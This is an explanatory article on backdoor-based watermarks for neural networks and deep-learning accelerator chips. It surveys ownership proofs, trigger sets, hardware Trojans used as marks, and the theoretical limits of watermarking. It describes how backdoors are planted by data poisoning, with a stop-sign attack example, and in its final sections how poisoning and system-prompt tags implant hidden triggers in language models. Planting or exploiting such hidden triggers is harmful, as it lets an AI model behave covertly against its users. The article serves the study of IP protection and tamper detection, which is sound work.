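# Key-sample backdoors as watermarks in neural networks and in the chips that run them

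## What is a key-sample watermark, and whom does it protect?

A key-sample watermark is an unusual behaviour that the owner of a neural network, or of the chip that runs it, builds in to recognise the property later. The marked version behaves like the original except on a few secret inputs, the key samples, where it gives answers that the owner chose in advance and that the original would not give. If a model or chip that someone else has gives those same answers, the owner has evidence of copying. Researchers developed the idea for networks around 2018 and extended it to chips in 2022.

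### Weights, and a hidden exception in them

A trained neural network is a function that takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and returns a response, such as the label "dog". It computes the response through millions of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. A training program adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled examples until the responses match the labels well enough. Training takes a great deal of data and computing time, but anyone with access to the resulting file of weights can copy it at almost no cost.

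Large networks have more weights than their task needs, and attackers were the first to exploit this spare capacity. They used it to add backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only on particular inputs. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Backdoors*, give the example of a self-driving car that reads traffic signs. The attacker adds pictures of stop signs with a yellow square on them to the training data, all labelled "speed limit sign". The trained network still reads ordinary stop signs correctly, but a yellow sticky note on a real one can make the car drive through without stopping. In one face-recognition attack that Li and colleagues survey, the attacker needed only five doctored samples in a training set of 600,000 images.

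Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) used the same trick for the owner's benefit in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*. They took 100 abstract images, gave each a random label, and trained image classifiers on them along with the normal training pictures. One image got the label "automobile". An abstract image has no right label, so ordinary training doesn't push a classifier toward "automobile", but the marked classifier gives the image that label every time.

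The watermark uses a hundred images, together called a trigger set, because a single match would prove little. An unmarked classifier with ten labels to choose from will sometimes give the chosen label by chance. On a standard dataset of small images in ten classes, an unmarked network matched 7% of the random labels, while the marked networks matched all of them.

The mark is technically a backdoor, but it differs from a malicious one in who plants it and why. The attacker in the car example wants a trigger that works on any stop sign, while an owner needs only a fixed list of inputs that no ordinary user will ever submit. Because the mark is a backdoor, a thief can try to remove it with methods developed to find and remove malicious ones.

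### The chip underneath

An accelerator is a chip, or the design for one, that runs neural networks efficiently. Its core is a large array of functional blocks, typically multiply-accumulate units, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A modern network has far more operations than a chip has blocks, so each block performs many operations, one after another, as Clements and Lao describe in *Resource Efficient Deep Learning Hardware Watermarks with Signature Alignment*.

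The assignment of operations to blocks is the hardware mapping. It can take the form of a table *H* of zeros and ones, with a row for each block and a column for each operation. For a toy chip with two blocks and a network of six operations, the mapping might be

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so that the first block carries out operations 1, 3 and 5 and the second block the rest. Now suppose the designer alters the first block. The alteration touches operations 1, 3 and 5 all at once, and also whatever that block computes for every other network that anyone runs on the chip. A mark in the weights concerns one model. A mark in the circuits is potentially everybody's problem.

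*DeepHardMark* (Clements and Lao, 2022) was the first to mark an accelerator despite this. The owner keeps a key model, which is an ordinary network with no backdoor, and one or more key samples. On any other chip, the key model gives its normal answer to a key sample. On the marked chip, small added circuits detect a rare bit pattern inside a functional block and flip some of the block's output bits, so the key model gives a wrong answer chosen by the owner. Since the same network and input behave normally on other chips, the anomaly must come from the marked chip.

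### Two owners and two kinds of theft

The model owner fears that someone will copy the weights. Adi and colleagues describe a company that sells trained networks and worries that a customer will share one in breach of the licence or resell it. Someone who is not a customer and never obtains the file can still query a model through its public interface and train an imitation on the answers. The imitation has its own weights, so whether the watermark carries over is a separate question. In either case, the owner will probably encounter the suspect model as an online service, where they can only submit inputs and see the responses.

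Chip designers face a different risk because many send their layouts to a foundry, often in another country, and other firms test and package the chips. *Hardware Security* (Rostami, Koushanfar and colleagues) lists design piracy and overbuilding among the threats this supply chain creates. In design piracy, someone takes the layout and has chips made from it. In overbuilding, a foundry makes more chips than were ordered, such as 12,000 instead of 10,000, and sells the surplus for itself. *ICMarks* (Zhang, Rajarathnam and colleagues, 2024), a study of watermarks for chip layouts, places the thief inside the fabrication or test company, with access to the complete layout.

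Clements and Lao assume that the pirate lacks the behavioural description of the design, which is the designer's account of what the circuit is supposed to do. This assumption is important because a pirate with that description could compare it with the circuit and look for parts that don't belong. Clements and Lao also assume that the pirate rents out the chip and lets customers load their own networks. Otherwise, the owner could not run the key model. This second assumption is reasonable for a cloud service, but not for a chip sealed inside a camera with one fixed model.

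When a manufacturer overbuilds, the surplus chips come off the same production line as the licensed ones and carry the same mark. The mark therefore shows whose design a chip contains, but the designer needs sales records to show that the chip was never paid for. Similarly, the mark does not show a model seller which customer leaked the model unless each customer's copy has its own trigger set.

### Why older circuit marks had spare room

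Engineers were marking circuits long before anyone marked an accelerator, and they often put the marks in unused parts of a design. One example is a state machine, a control circuit that steps through a fixed set of states according to its inputs, as a traffic light steps from green to amber to red. In many state machines, some combinations of inputs never occur in a given state, so the designer never specified what should follow. The owner can add a transition there that carries part of a signature.

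*A Public-Key Watermarking Technique for IP Designs* (Abdel-Hamid, Tahar and Aboulhamid, 2005) gives a procedure for this. It condenses the owner's message into 128 bits, then moves through the machine's states, placing a few bits at each step. In the paper's worked example, the first bits are 00. The starting state already has a transition that outputs 00, so the procedure counts that transition as part of the mark. The next bits are 11. The new state has no transition with that output, but it has one unused input combination, so the procedure adds a transition there. The last bits are 01, and the state reached by then has no free inputs, so the procedure adds one input bit to the whole machine. That bit stays at 0 in normal use, and the owner sets it to 1 to follow the added transition.

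Abdel-Hamid and colleagues state a theorem that the marked machine behaves exactly like the original as long as the extra bits keep their normal value. An owner whose design has room for those bits can therefore add a mark without changing the machine's normal behavior.

However, a pirate would also look for a watermark in spare room. *Highway to HAL* (2019), which presents a tool for analysing circuits, gives an example from FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can reconfigure. These compute with small lookup tables. When one input of a table is permanently connected to 0 or 1, some of the table's entries become unreachable, and one older scheme stored the owner's signature in those entries. The HAL tool finds tables with such an input and wipes any unreachable entries that aren't zero. Access is also a problem. According to the survey presented in Semiconductor Engineering's *Rethinking Watermark*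 (2022), earlier circuit watermarks rest on assumptions that modern chips, with their deeply embedded components, do not meet.

Arithmetic arrays have no unused input cases in which to place a watermark. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, each with a correct product that the designer cannot rule out some network needing one day. Clements and Lao (2024), in *Reliable Hardware Watermarks for Deep Learning Systems*, give this as the reason why the state-machine methods do not carry over. They instead rely on neural networks tolerating most small errors in their arithmetic, which lets a mark take over a case that is in use, provided that the case is rare. The drawback is that the owner of an accelerator has to measure how much else changes, whereas the owner of a state machine can prove that nothing else does.

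The other idea came from hardware Trojans, malicious circuits that an adversary adds to a chip during design or manufacture. A Trojan has a trigger, which detects a rare condition, and a payload, which does the damage. In 2019 Shayan, Basu and Karri proposed that designers plant Trojans in their own circuits as watermarks. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the designer adds unique triggers to the netlist (the list of a circuit's gates and connections), and the circuit malfunctions when a trigger activates.

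All three also worked on a variant, which *High-Level Synthesis of Benevolent Trojans* (Pilato, Basu and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. A secret setting or a secret sequence of inputs switches the circuit into test mode, where it runs a scrambled version of its own function. A random draw decides whether the scrambled version keeps each eligible operation, and the output serves as the signature. With 100 such operations, each kept with probability one half, the chance that another designer's draw produces the same scrambled function is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. This mark can't spoil useful work either, because the circuit does none in test mode. *DeepHardMark* lacks that protection, because its trigger circuits remain active while the chip runs customers' networks.

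### Other ways to show where something came from

A fingerprint, as Clements and Lao use the term, leaves the model unchanged. The owner looks for characteristic responses in a finished model and later checks whether a suspect model shares them. This doesn't reduce accuracy, and it works even for a model already in circulation. However, the owner can't choose the responses and has to rely on those that training happened to produce.

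Some watermarks are patterns in a network's weights that the owner reads directly. The first watermarks for deep networks, which Uchida and colleagues published in 2017, were of this kind. An extra term in the training objective pushes the weights towards the pattern. Reading the pattern requires the weights, which a thief who only sells answers over the internet has no reason to hand over. Adi and colleagues raise another objection, that anyone who learns the key can remove the watermark, so the key can be used only once. They concede that the remedy they devised for their own watermarks would also work here.

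A key-sample watermark marks the model itself, and the model's ordinary output carries no sign of it. This differs from watermarks on generated text or images, which let people tell that a machine made them.

Chip designers can instead hide the signature in the physical layout. Zhang and colleagues do this by choosing where certain cells sit on the chip. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (Kahng and Liu, 2026) derives marks in the placement, clock wiring and routing from one 32-byte secret key. The scheme's security depends only on that key, so its workings can be public. Layout marks leave the circuit's function unchanged, a considerable advantage over *DeepHardMark*. But the owner has to recover the layout to read them, which is impossible from the outside if the chip is in a pirate's data centre, whereas key samples can be checked over a connection.

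### Owner, suspect and judge

An ownership dispute involves an owner, who claims to have made the model or design; a suspect, which is the model or chip under examination; and a judge, a third party whom both sides trust to run the test. Whoever holds the suspect may have stolen it or bought it in good faith. In the simplest procedure, the owner gives the key samples to the judge, who submits them to the suspect and counts the matching answers. However, anyone who has seen the key samples can retrain the model on them and erase the mark, as Adi and colleagues point out. One solution is an honest judge who keeps the samples confidential. For owners who need to convince the public repeatedly, Adi and colleagues sketch a cryptographic protocol.

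The judge must also be sure that the owner chose the key samples before seeing the suspect. Any classifier gives *some* label to an abstract image, so a cheat could run a hundred such images through somebody else's model, write down the labels and present the list as an old secret. The defence is a commitment, which is a value that the owner computes from the secret and publishes. Nobody can work out the secret from this value. When the owner later reveals the secret, anyone can check it against the published value, and the owner cannot swap in a different secret that also fits.

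Adi and colleagues suggest posting the commitment on a time-stamped public board such as a blockchain. Abdel-Hamid and colleagues had earlier assigned a similar role to a watermarking authority, which issues time-stamped signatures to designers and keeps a register of them.

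## What exactly must a marked model or chip satisfy?

Researchers define a valid mark in two different ways. Clements and Lao specify the answer that a marked system should give to every input. Adi and colleagues specify what a cheat or a thief must be unable to do, and otherwise require only that the marked model be about as accurate as an unmarked one.

### A condition on every input

Take a network $F$, a key sample $x_k$ and an answer $y_k$ that the owner chooses. In the definition of Clements and Lao, the marked network $F_P$ should behave like this:

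$$F_P(x) = \begin{cases} y_k & \text{when } x = x_k \\ F(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{with } y_k \neq F(x_k)$$

The condition on the right requires the chosen answer to differ from $F$'s own, because a match with an answer that $F$ gives anyway would prove nothing. The chosen answer may still be correct. For example, if $F$ mistakes a cat in a picture for a dog, the owner could use that picture as a key sample with the answer "cat".

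For a chip, the weights stay as they are and the arithmetic changes. The designer picks the functional blocks to alter and records the choice in a row $B$ of zeros and ones. Multiplying $B$ by the mapping table $H$ gives a row with a one for every operation that runs on an altered block. On the toy chip with two blocks and six operations, altering the first block means $B = (1\;0)$, so $BH = (1\;0\;1\;0\;1\;0)$. Another row, $\delta$, lists a numerical change for each operation, and the entry-by-entry product $\delta \odot BH$ keeps only the changes that the altered blocks can produce. If $F_k$ is the key model and the superscript stands for the altered arithmetic, the requirement becomes

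$$F_k^{\,\delta \odot BH}(x) = \begin{cases} y_k & \text{when } x = x_k \\ F_k(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every other network $F$ that anyone runs on the chip must also stay unchanged, so $F^{\,\delta \odot BH}(x) = F(x)$ for all inputs.

Clements and Lao present the first of these conditions as an ideal, and on a chip the second can only be an ideal too. Their trigger circuits monitor the numbers that enter a block. If one of them fires when the block multiplies 37 by 90, then a network that only multiplies its input by 37 will give a wrong product on the marked chip when the input is 90. Another photograph can likewise set off the trigger in the key model, though that need not change the label. The designer can make such accidents rare in the networks that people run, but cannot rule them out.

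### Ownership as a series of games

Adi and colleagues take their approach from cryptography. They write $f$ for the ground truth, meaning the label that a person would give, and they leave $f$ undefined for inputs such as abstract images that have no right label. A watermarking scheme then consists of three algorithms:

- KeyGen produces a secret marking key and a public verification key. In their construction, the marking key contains the trigger set with its labels, and the verification key is a list of commitments, one for each image and one for each label.
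- Mark takes a model $M$ and the marking key and returns a marked model $\hat{M}$.
- Verify takes both keys and a suspect model and answers 1 or 0. It checks that the chosen labels differ from the ground truth, that the commitments match the marking key, and that the suspect gives the chosen labels on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of the trigger set.

Each property the scheme must have can be described as a game. If the game has an opponent, the scheme has the property if every efficient opponent has only a negligible chance of winning. A chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and every other inverse power of $n$ as the security parameter $n$ grows. In this scheme, $n$ is also the number of trigger images.

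The games for correctness and functionality preservation have no opponent. For correctness, the owner generates the keys, marks a model and runs Verify, which must output 1. For functionality preservation, the owner checks that $M$ and $\hat{M}$ have about the same accuracy on inputs that have a correct label.

Non-trivial ownership requires that a cheat cannot claim models they have never seen. The cheat produces a key pair before the owner trains and marks a model, and wins if Verify accepts that pair for the model. Winning is hard because Verify requires wrong labels. If the cheat picks ordinary photographs, an accurate model will nearly always label them correctly. If the cheat picks abstract images, Adi and colleagues assume that the model labels them at random, so with ten labels the cheat's chosen label fails to match the model's nine times in ten. The proof needs this assumption,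 but it may not hold for real networks, because two networks trained on the same photographs could well tend towards the same label for the same abstract image.

In the unremovability game, a thief receives the marked model, the verification key and as many correct labels as they request. The thief wins by returning a model that is as accurate as the original and for which Verify outputs 0. No scheme could satisfy this definition literally, because the thief can discard the stolen model and efficiently train a new one without the mark. Adi and colleagues therefore limit their proof to thieves who have much less computing time than training takes.

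Unforgeability requires that someone who sees $\hat{M}$ and the owner's verification key, but not the marking key, cannot produce a marking key and a model that Verify accepts with that verification key. The forger may use any model, including one trained to give whatever labels they like. The commitments are the obstacle, because nobody can open them to anything except the owner's images and labels.

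None of these games covers a cheat who fits a key pair to a model they already have, so the verification key must be public beforehand.

### What the theorem takes for granted

Adi and colleagues prove that their scheme has all five properties, provided that secure commitments exist and that the marking method produces what they call a strong backdoor. Cryptographers already have many good commitment schemes, so the difficult part is producing a strong backdoor.

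One requirement is that two trigger sets drawn at random almost never share an image, which is easy to arrange. The other is persistency. Suppose a procedure $\mathcal{A}$ takes the marked model and, within time $t$, removes the mark by returning an accurate model that answers the trigger inputs correctly. Persistency requires that $\mathcal{A}$ also return an accurate model within time $t$ when it starts from any other model, even one with random weights. Removing the mark therefore takes as long as training from scratch, so starting from the stolen model saves no time.

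Given persistency, unremovability has a short proof. The thief also holds the verification key, so the proof first shows that this key doesn't help. It replaces the key's commitments one at a time with commitments to unrelated trigger sets. Because a commitment hides its content, the thief can't detect the change and succeeds just as often. The thief therefore has a procedure that removes the mark using the model alone. By persistency, the same procedure turns any useless model into an accurate one in much less time than training takes, which contradicts the proof's starting assumption that no procedure can do this.

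The theorem shows that a strong backdoor gives a good watermark, but it doesn't show that any network has a strong backdoor. Assuming that one does is bold, because a trained network is normally a very useful starting point for further training. People fine-tune models (train them a little further) because it takes much less computation than starting over. Persistency requires that no procedure with such a small amount of computation, including those nobody has thought of yet, can remove the mark and keep the accuracy. Adi and colleagues support this assumption with fine-tuning experiments, but experiments can only cover procedures that somebody has tried.

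They also mention that the thief could instead be allowed unlimited computing time but only a limited number of correct labels. That would better describe a wealthy competitor who lacks the owner's data. Their theorem does not protect against such a competitor, who has the computing time to train from scratch.

### Two meanings of "unchanged"

Clements and Lao want the marked system to give the same answers as the original, whereas Adi and colleagues want it to be as accurate as the original. Two equally accurate systems can give different answers on many inputs. For example, if two classifiers each get 94% of 10,000 photographs right, but one errs on the first 600 and the other on the last 600, their answers differ on 1,200 photographs, or 12%.

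No larger disagreement is possible at that accuracy, because whenever two classifiers disagree, at least one of them is wrong. For any two classifiers $F$ and $G$ with disagreement rate $d$,

$$|\text{Acc}(F) - \text{Acc}(G)| \;\le\; d \;\le\; (1 - \text{Acc}(F)) + (1 - \text{Acc}(G))$$

The difference in accuracy between a marked and an unmarked model is only a lower limit on how often their outputs differ. On the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, Adi and colleagues measured an accuracy of 93.42% for an unmarked model and 93.81% for one trained with the mark from the start. Given these accuracies, the two models could disagree on anywhere from 0.39% to 12.77% of the test images.

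Few researchers report the disagreement itself, but Lao, Zhao and colleagues do in *DeepAuth*, which marks models so that later tampering can be detected. They made 1,024 differently marked models and sorted the changed answers into three groups: right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to a different wrong answer. The first two groups offset each other in the accuracy, and the third doesn't affect it. The table gives the average size of each group as a percentage of the validation images. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

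| Dataset and learning rate | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong | All changed answers | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.0001 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.000001 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.00001 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 2.39 | 0.06 |

In the third row, about 208 answers in every 10,000 changed, although the average accuracy did not. Lao and colleagues had tried to prevent this by checking a small batch of validation images during marking and stopping once a set share of the answers had changed (0.05% for MNIST and 0.2% for CIFAR-10). The final share of changed answers is about ten times the threshold on both datasets. Either a small batch does not reliably represent the other images, or the published thresholds are wrong by a factor of ten.

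Other sources conflate giving the same answers with performing equally well. *An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines "utility preservation" as a low disagreement rate between the marked and unmarked models on a test set, but its experiments report accuracy, which was about 79% both before and after marking. Two models with that accuracy could disagree on roughly 40% of the images. Clements and Lao likewise set a condition on every input but evaluate their chips by differences in accuracy. MPAI, a standards body, uses the term "imperceptibility" in its specification for tracing neural networks, and calculates it as the difference between the marked and unmarked models' performance scores, divided by the unmarked model's score. Equal scores therefore give a perfect result, regardless of how many answers changed.

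The right meaning depends on the customer. Someone who buys an image classifier mostly cares how often it is correct. There may also be no original to compare it with, because an owner who trains the mark in from the start never has an unmarked version, and a second training run without the mark would produce different errors. Chip customers, however, bring networks they have already tested elsewhere and expect the same answers, including the mistakes. A chip also always has an original to compare it with, at least in theory, because the correct result of every multiplication is known in advance.

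### Why the function has to change somewhere

An owner who can only submit inputs and read answers needs a mark that shows in the answers. Could an owner who can inspect the suspect's code or weights use a mark that leaves every answer unchanged?

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) shows that an indistinguishability obfuscator could remove such a mark. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but is hard to understand. An indistinguishability obfuscator also guarantees that if two programs have the same size and compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which of the two an obfuscated program came from.

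Let $C$ be the original program and $C^*$ the marked one, which by assumption computes exactly the same function. We can add useless code to $C$ until it is as long as $C^*$. A thief who holds $C^*$ runs it through the obfuscator, without having to know what the mark looks like or where it is. Suppose the padded original is obfuscated too. The owner's detection procedure finds no mark in the obfuscated original, since a sensible procedure must find nothing in almost all unmarked programs. If it still found the mark in the thief's version, it would tell the two obfuscated programs apart, which no efficient procedure can do under the obfuscator's guarantee. Hence it finds no mark in the thief's version either.

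Barak and colleagues show that even a weak form of watermarking, which requires only that every thief sometimes fail to remove the mark, is impossible if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. They also rule out a stronger definition without assuming that any obfuscator exists. To do this, they construct programs whose original source code anyone can recover from any working copy, although queries alone reveal almost nothing about it. A thief can therefore recover the unmarked source whatever mark the owner adds. This second result shows only that no method works for all programs, and there is no reason to think that image classifiers resemble these constructions.

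Barak and colleagues saw little hope that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator existed, but in 2013 cryptographers proposed a candidate for all circuits, which made the argument much more relevant. It still limits what an owner can be promised, but a real thief would sooner fine-tune a network than obfuscate it.

Barak and colleagues also point out a way around their result, which is to let the marked program give a different answer at one random input. The marked and original programs then compute different functions, so the guarantee no longer applies. The owner could even use the obfuscator to hide the altered input from the thief. In 2016, cryptographers used this approach to mark pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key and produce outputs that look random to anyone without it. The marked program agrees with the original on all but a negligible share of inputs. Under cryptographic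 assumptions, no efficient thief can turn it into an unmarked program that still matches the original on even a small fraction of inputs.

That is a far stronger guarantee than anyone has for a neural network. Liu and Zhandry (2024) write in *Composability in Watermarking Schemes* that provably secure watermarking still seems limited to cryptographic tasks such as evaluating pseudorandom functions, signing and decrypting. A likely reason, from Barak and colleagues, is that anyone who can learn a function exactly by asking for its values can use the answers to write a new, unmarked program for it. Nobody can learn a pseudorandom function this way. An image classifier is close to the opposite case, since it was itself learned from examples and a thief will usually settle for an approximate copy.

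### How far around the key sample?

If the mark has to change the function somewhere, it should ideally do so only at the key samples, as Clements and Lao's definition requires. For a network, this conflicts with the goal of making the mark last.

A classifier computes a score for each label and answers with the highest. Let $g(x)$ be the score of the chosen label $y_k$ minus the best score among the other labels, so that the network answers $y_k$ whenever $g(x)$ is positive. At the key sample, $g(x_k) = m$ is the safety margin. If a thief fine-tunes the model and the scores shift, the mark survives as long as $g(x_k)$ falls by less than $m$. The owner therefore wants $m$ to be large. But scores change gradually from one input to the next. If moving the input by a distance $r$ changes $g$ by at most $Lr$, for some constant $L$, then every input closer to $x_k$ than

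$$r = \frac{m}{L}$$

gets the chosen label too. A large margin brings a whole neighbourhood of changed answers with it. To confine the change to one image, the owner has to accept a thin margin or make the scores drop very steeply around that image. Nor would a mark confined to one image be much use against a thief who slightly blurs or recompresses every incoming picture.

The neighbourhood of a key sample is a tiny share of all possible images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. If each number may move up or down by one step, a key sample has $3^{3072}$ near-copies, which is less than one part in $10^{5900}$ of all possible images. A mark can therefore violate a condition that covers every input and still change only a negligible share of the function. This guarantees little, however, because almost all possible images are random noise. The proof of functionality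 preservation by Adi and colleagues counts inputs in this way, adding $n/|D|$ to the model's error, where $n$ is the size of the trigger set and $|D|$ is the number of possible inputs. Users are affected only if a picture they might submit lies in the neighbourhood, so abstract images are good key samples because ordinary photographs are far from them.

Some owners use a trigger pattern instead of individual key samples. Huang and colleagues use a square of 5 by 5 pixels in the bottom right corner, and the marked model should label any photograph with that square as class 0. Their model did so for about 90% of such photographs. This mark doesn't depend on any particular image, but adding the square to any photograph can spoil the model's answer.

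The conflict takes a different form in a chip, because a trigger circuit compares bits and has no margin. A slight change to the key sample can alter the numbers that reach the block, so the trigger may not fire. The designer could make the circuit ignore a few bits to tolerate small changes, but it would then also fire more often while customers run their own networks.

### Marks that should break

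The marks discussed so far are meant to survive changes to the model. In *DeepAuth*, Lao and colleagues instead propose a signature that should vanish as soon as anyone modifies the model, so that a user can check whether a deployed model is still the one the builder released. They compare it to watermarks on photographs, where a "robust" mark survives filters and format changes and helps to trace the source, while a "fragile" mark disappears when someone edits the picture. (Barak and colleagues use "fragility" for the opposite property, that a mark is hard to remove without changing the program's behaviour.) Someone who tampers with a *DeepAuth* model wins if the signature is still intact afterwards, whereas the adversary in the unremovability game wins by making Verify output 0.

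Lao and colleagues deliberately use the relation between margin and survival. They start from an ordinary photograph and change it step by step until the model gives a wrong label. They keep only pictures that needed an unusually large change, since these are far from anything a user would submit. Then they adjust each picture until the scores of the wrong label and the original label differ by less than 0.0005. This puts the key sample right beside the decision boundary, where the model switches from one label to the other.

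Embedding the signature means retraining the model so that the key sample gets its original label back. The retraining also includes the pictures from one step earlier and one step later, with their labels unchanged, so the boundary can move only a tiny distance, from just before the key sample to just after it. This is about as close as a network comes to a change at a single point, but almost any later training undoes it.

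In their tests, Lao and colleagues used ten key samples per check and varied how many wrong answers they would tolerate. When they fine-tuned only the last layer of a model, no signature survived intact. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, five rounds of fine-tuning were enough to erase the signature. Embedding it there had lowered accuracy by 0.92 to 1.57 percentage points. They also planted malicious backdoors in marked models 1,000 times. On CIFAR-10, every tampered model failed the check, even when 40% of the answers could be wrong. With the digit classifier, about a quarter of the tampered models passed at that tolerance, and 2% gave all ten expected answers.

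## How is the mark written into a model's weights?

When an owner trains a network on the key samples along with its ordinary data, the same weights produce both the ordinary answers and the ones the owner chose for the key samples, so no separate part of the network holds the mark. Cryptographers have suggested instead leaving the trained weights alone and adding a component that checks every input for a secret signature.

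### Mixing the key samples into the training data

Training goes through the data in batches. After each batch, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right labels a low probability. In 2018, Adi and colleagues used batches of 100 photographs (256 for ImageNet) and added two abstract images from the trigger set to each batch. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to label $y$ on input $x$. If $B$ is the batch of photographs and $K$ the pair of key samples, the loss is

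$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)\in B} \log p_\theta(y\mid x) \;-\; \sum_{(x_k,\,y_k)\in K}\log p_\theta(y_k\mid x_k)$$

Both sums have the same form, so training treats the label "automobile" on an abstract image like the label on a photograph of a car.

Two key samples per batch are enough because the trigger set has only 100 images. One pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs takes 500 batches and includes 1,000 key samples, so the network sees each photograph once and each abstract image ten times. Over the 60 passes of a full training run, it sees each abstract image about 600 times, which is plenty for memorising a label that follows no rule. Adi and colleagues also tried four and eight key samples per batch, but two worked best. They suspect the reason is batch normalisation, a step that rescales the network's internal values using averages over the batch. More key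 samples in a batch have more influence on those averages, which slows training.

The owner can start from random weights or take a finished model and continue training it with the key samples. The second option is cheaper and works for a product that already exists. Adi and colleagues tried both with an 18-layer image classifier:

| Dataset | Model | Test accuracy (%) | Trigger-set accuracy (%) |
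|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unmarked | 93.42 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked from scratch | 93.81 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Marked after training | 93.65 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Unmarked | 74.01 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked from scratch | 73.67 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Marked after training | 73.62 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet | Unmarked | 66.64 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet | Marked from scratch | 66.51 | 100.0 |

The marked models did slightly better than the unmarked one on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on the other datasets. The gaps are less than half a point and are probably the usual variation between training runs, since there is no reason to expect a mark to improve a classifier. The two ways of embedding the mark look equally good by this measure, but marks trained in from the start last longer when a thief fine-tunes the model.

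### What can serve as a key sample?

Instead of using abstract images, an owner can add a pattern to ordinary pictures. *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* (Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues, 2019) compared abstract images with two such patterns. The first is a logo or a piece of text, which in the experiments was the word "TEST" in a box of 26 by 10 pixels. The box was always in the same place, and every picture with it got the same label. These pictures were drawn equally from all classes, so only the box predicted the label. The second pattern is a fixed sample of random noise that the owner adds to each picture.

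When key samples are marked with text or noise, or with the corner square that Huang and colleagues used, the network learns a rule, so the owner can make as many key samples as needed. But anyone who gets hold of a few can probably work out the pattern. With abstract images, the network memorises each one, so the owner has to test a suspect network with the same images that were in the training data. Adi and colleagues chose both the images and their labels at random, so someone who learns some of them learns nothing about the rest, which helps an owner who has to prove ownership more than once.

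Key samples can also lie near the decision boundary. Adi and colleagues describe a 2017 method by Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan, which makes small changes to ordinary inputs to try to fool the network. Some of the altered inputs succeed and others don't. The owner then fine-tunes the network until it labels all of them correctly, which shifts the boundary a little. The mark therefore doesn't require the network to give users wrong answers. But an unmarked network that the altered inputs don't fool will also label them correctly, and so will appear to carry the mark. The method therefore relies on the inputs that fool one network to fool others too, and Adi and colleagues note that it is unclear when this happens.

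### Why training spreads the change

The previous section showed that a key sample with a large safety margin has a neighbourhood of inputs that get the same answer. Training creates this neighbourhood without anyone asking for it. Let $g(x)$ again be the score of the chosen label minus the best score among the other labels. A training step on the key sample $x_k$ moves the weights a small distance $\eta$ along the gradient, the direction in which $g(x_k)$ rises fastest. For any other input $x$, the same step changes $g$ by about

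$$\Delta g(x) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta g(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta g(x_k)$$

At the key sample $x_k$, the product is a square, so it is positive. If $x$ resembles the key sample, the network processes both in nearly the same way, so the two gradients are nearly equal and the chosen label gains almost as much on $x$ as on $x_k$.

Only other training data can counteract this. Each batch also includes photographs with their own labels, and training on these restores the model's accuracy on photographs. The training data has no similar examples for other abstract images, so some of them have probably changed labels too, but hardly anybody will ever submit one.

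For a pattern mark, some spread is the whole point, and the owner has to worry about where it stops. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, measured this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which learned to reply with a fixed phrase whenever a text had a certain property. After training on 10,000 texts with the property, the models gave the phrase for most new texts that had it, and for quite a few that didn't:

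| Property | New texts with the property (%) | New texts without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A grammatical template | 84 | 12 |
| A writing style | 76 | 18 |
| A statistical pattern of word choice | 89 | 9 |

A mark that spoils 9% to 18% of a model's other answers would be useless to an owner. Rare, artificial triggers should spoil far fewer answers than writing styles used as triggers.

Kaneko also ran a more controlled experiment with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, the model had to give the phrase if the number at a secret position was 512 or more. After 10,000 trigger examples, the four models did so for 81% to 92% of new lists that met the condition and 4% to 9% of those that didn't. The other version used a much harder rule: multiply the 16 numbers by 16 secret weights, add the results, divide by 1,024 and check whether the remainder is 512 or more. The models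 memorised most of their training examples, but on new lists they gave the phrase about equally often whether or not the rule called for it. Depending on the model, they gave it for 8% to 30% of the lists that should not have triggered it. So even a model that has merely memorised its examples can misfire on inputs that resemble them. These rates don't carry over to a hundred abstract images, because half of all possible lists were triggers in this experiment.

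### Marks in language models

A language model answers with text, so its owner can choose the secret response more freely. In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a fixed line that names the model's makers. The trigger is a secret tag in the system prompt, the instructions an operator gives the model before the user's first message. They fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 13 billion weights on 200 ordinary exchanges and 200 exchanges with the tag. All four then gave the line every time the tag was present and never without it. Marking the Llama 3.1 model took about two and a half minutes. In further tests, that model and Qwen2.5 needed only 10 to 20 examples with the tag.

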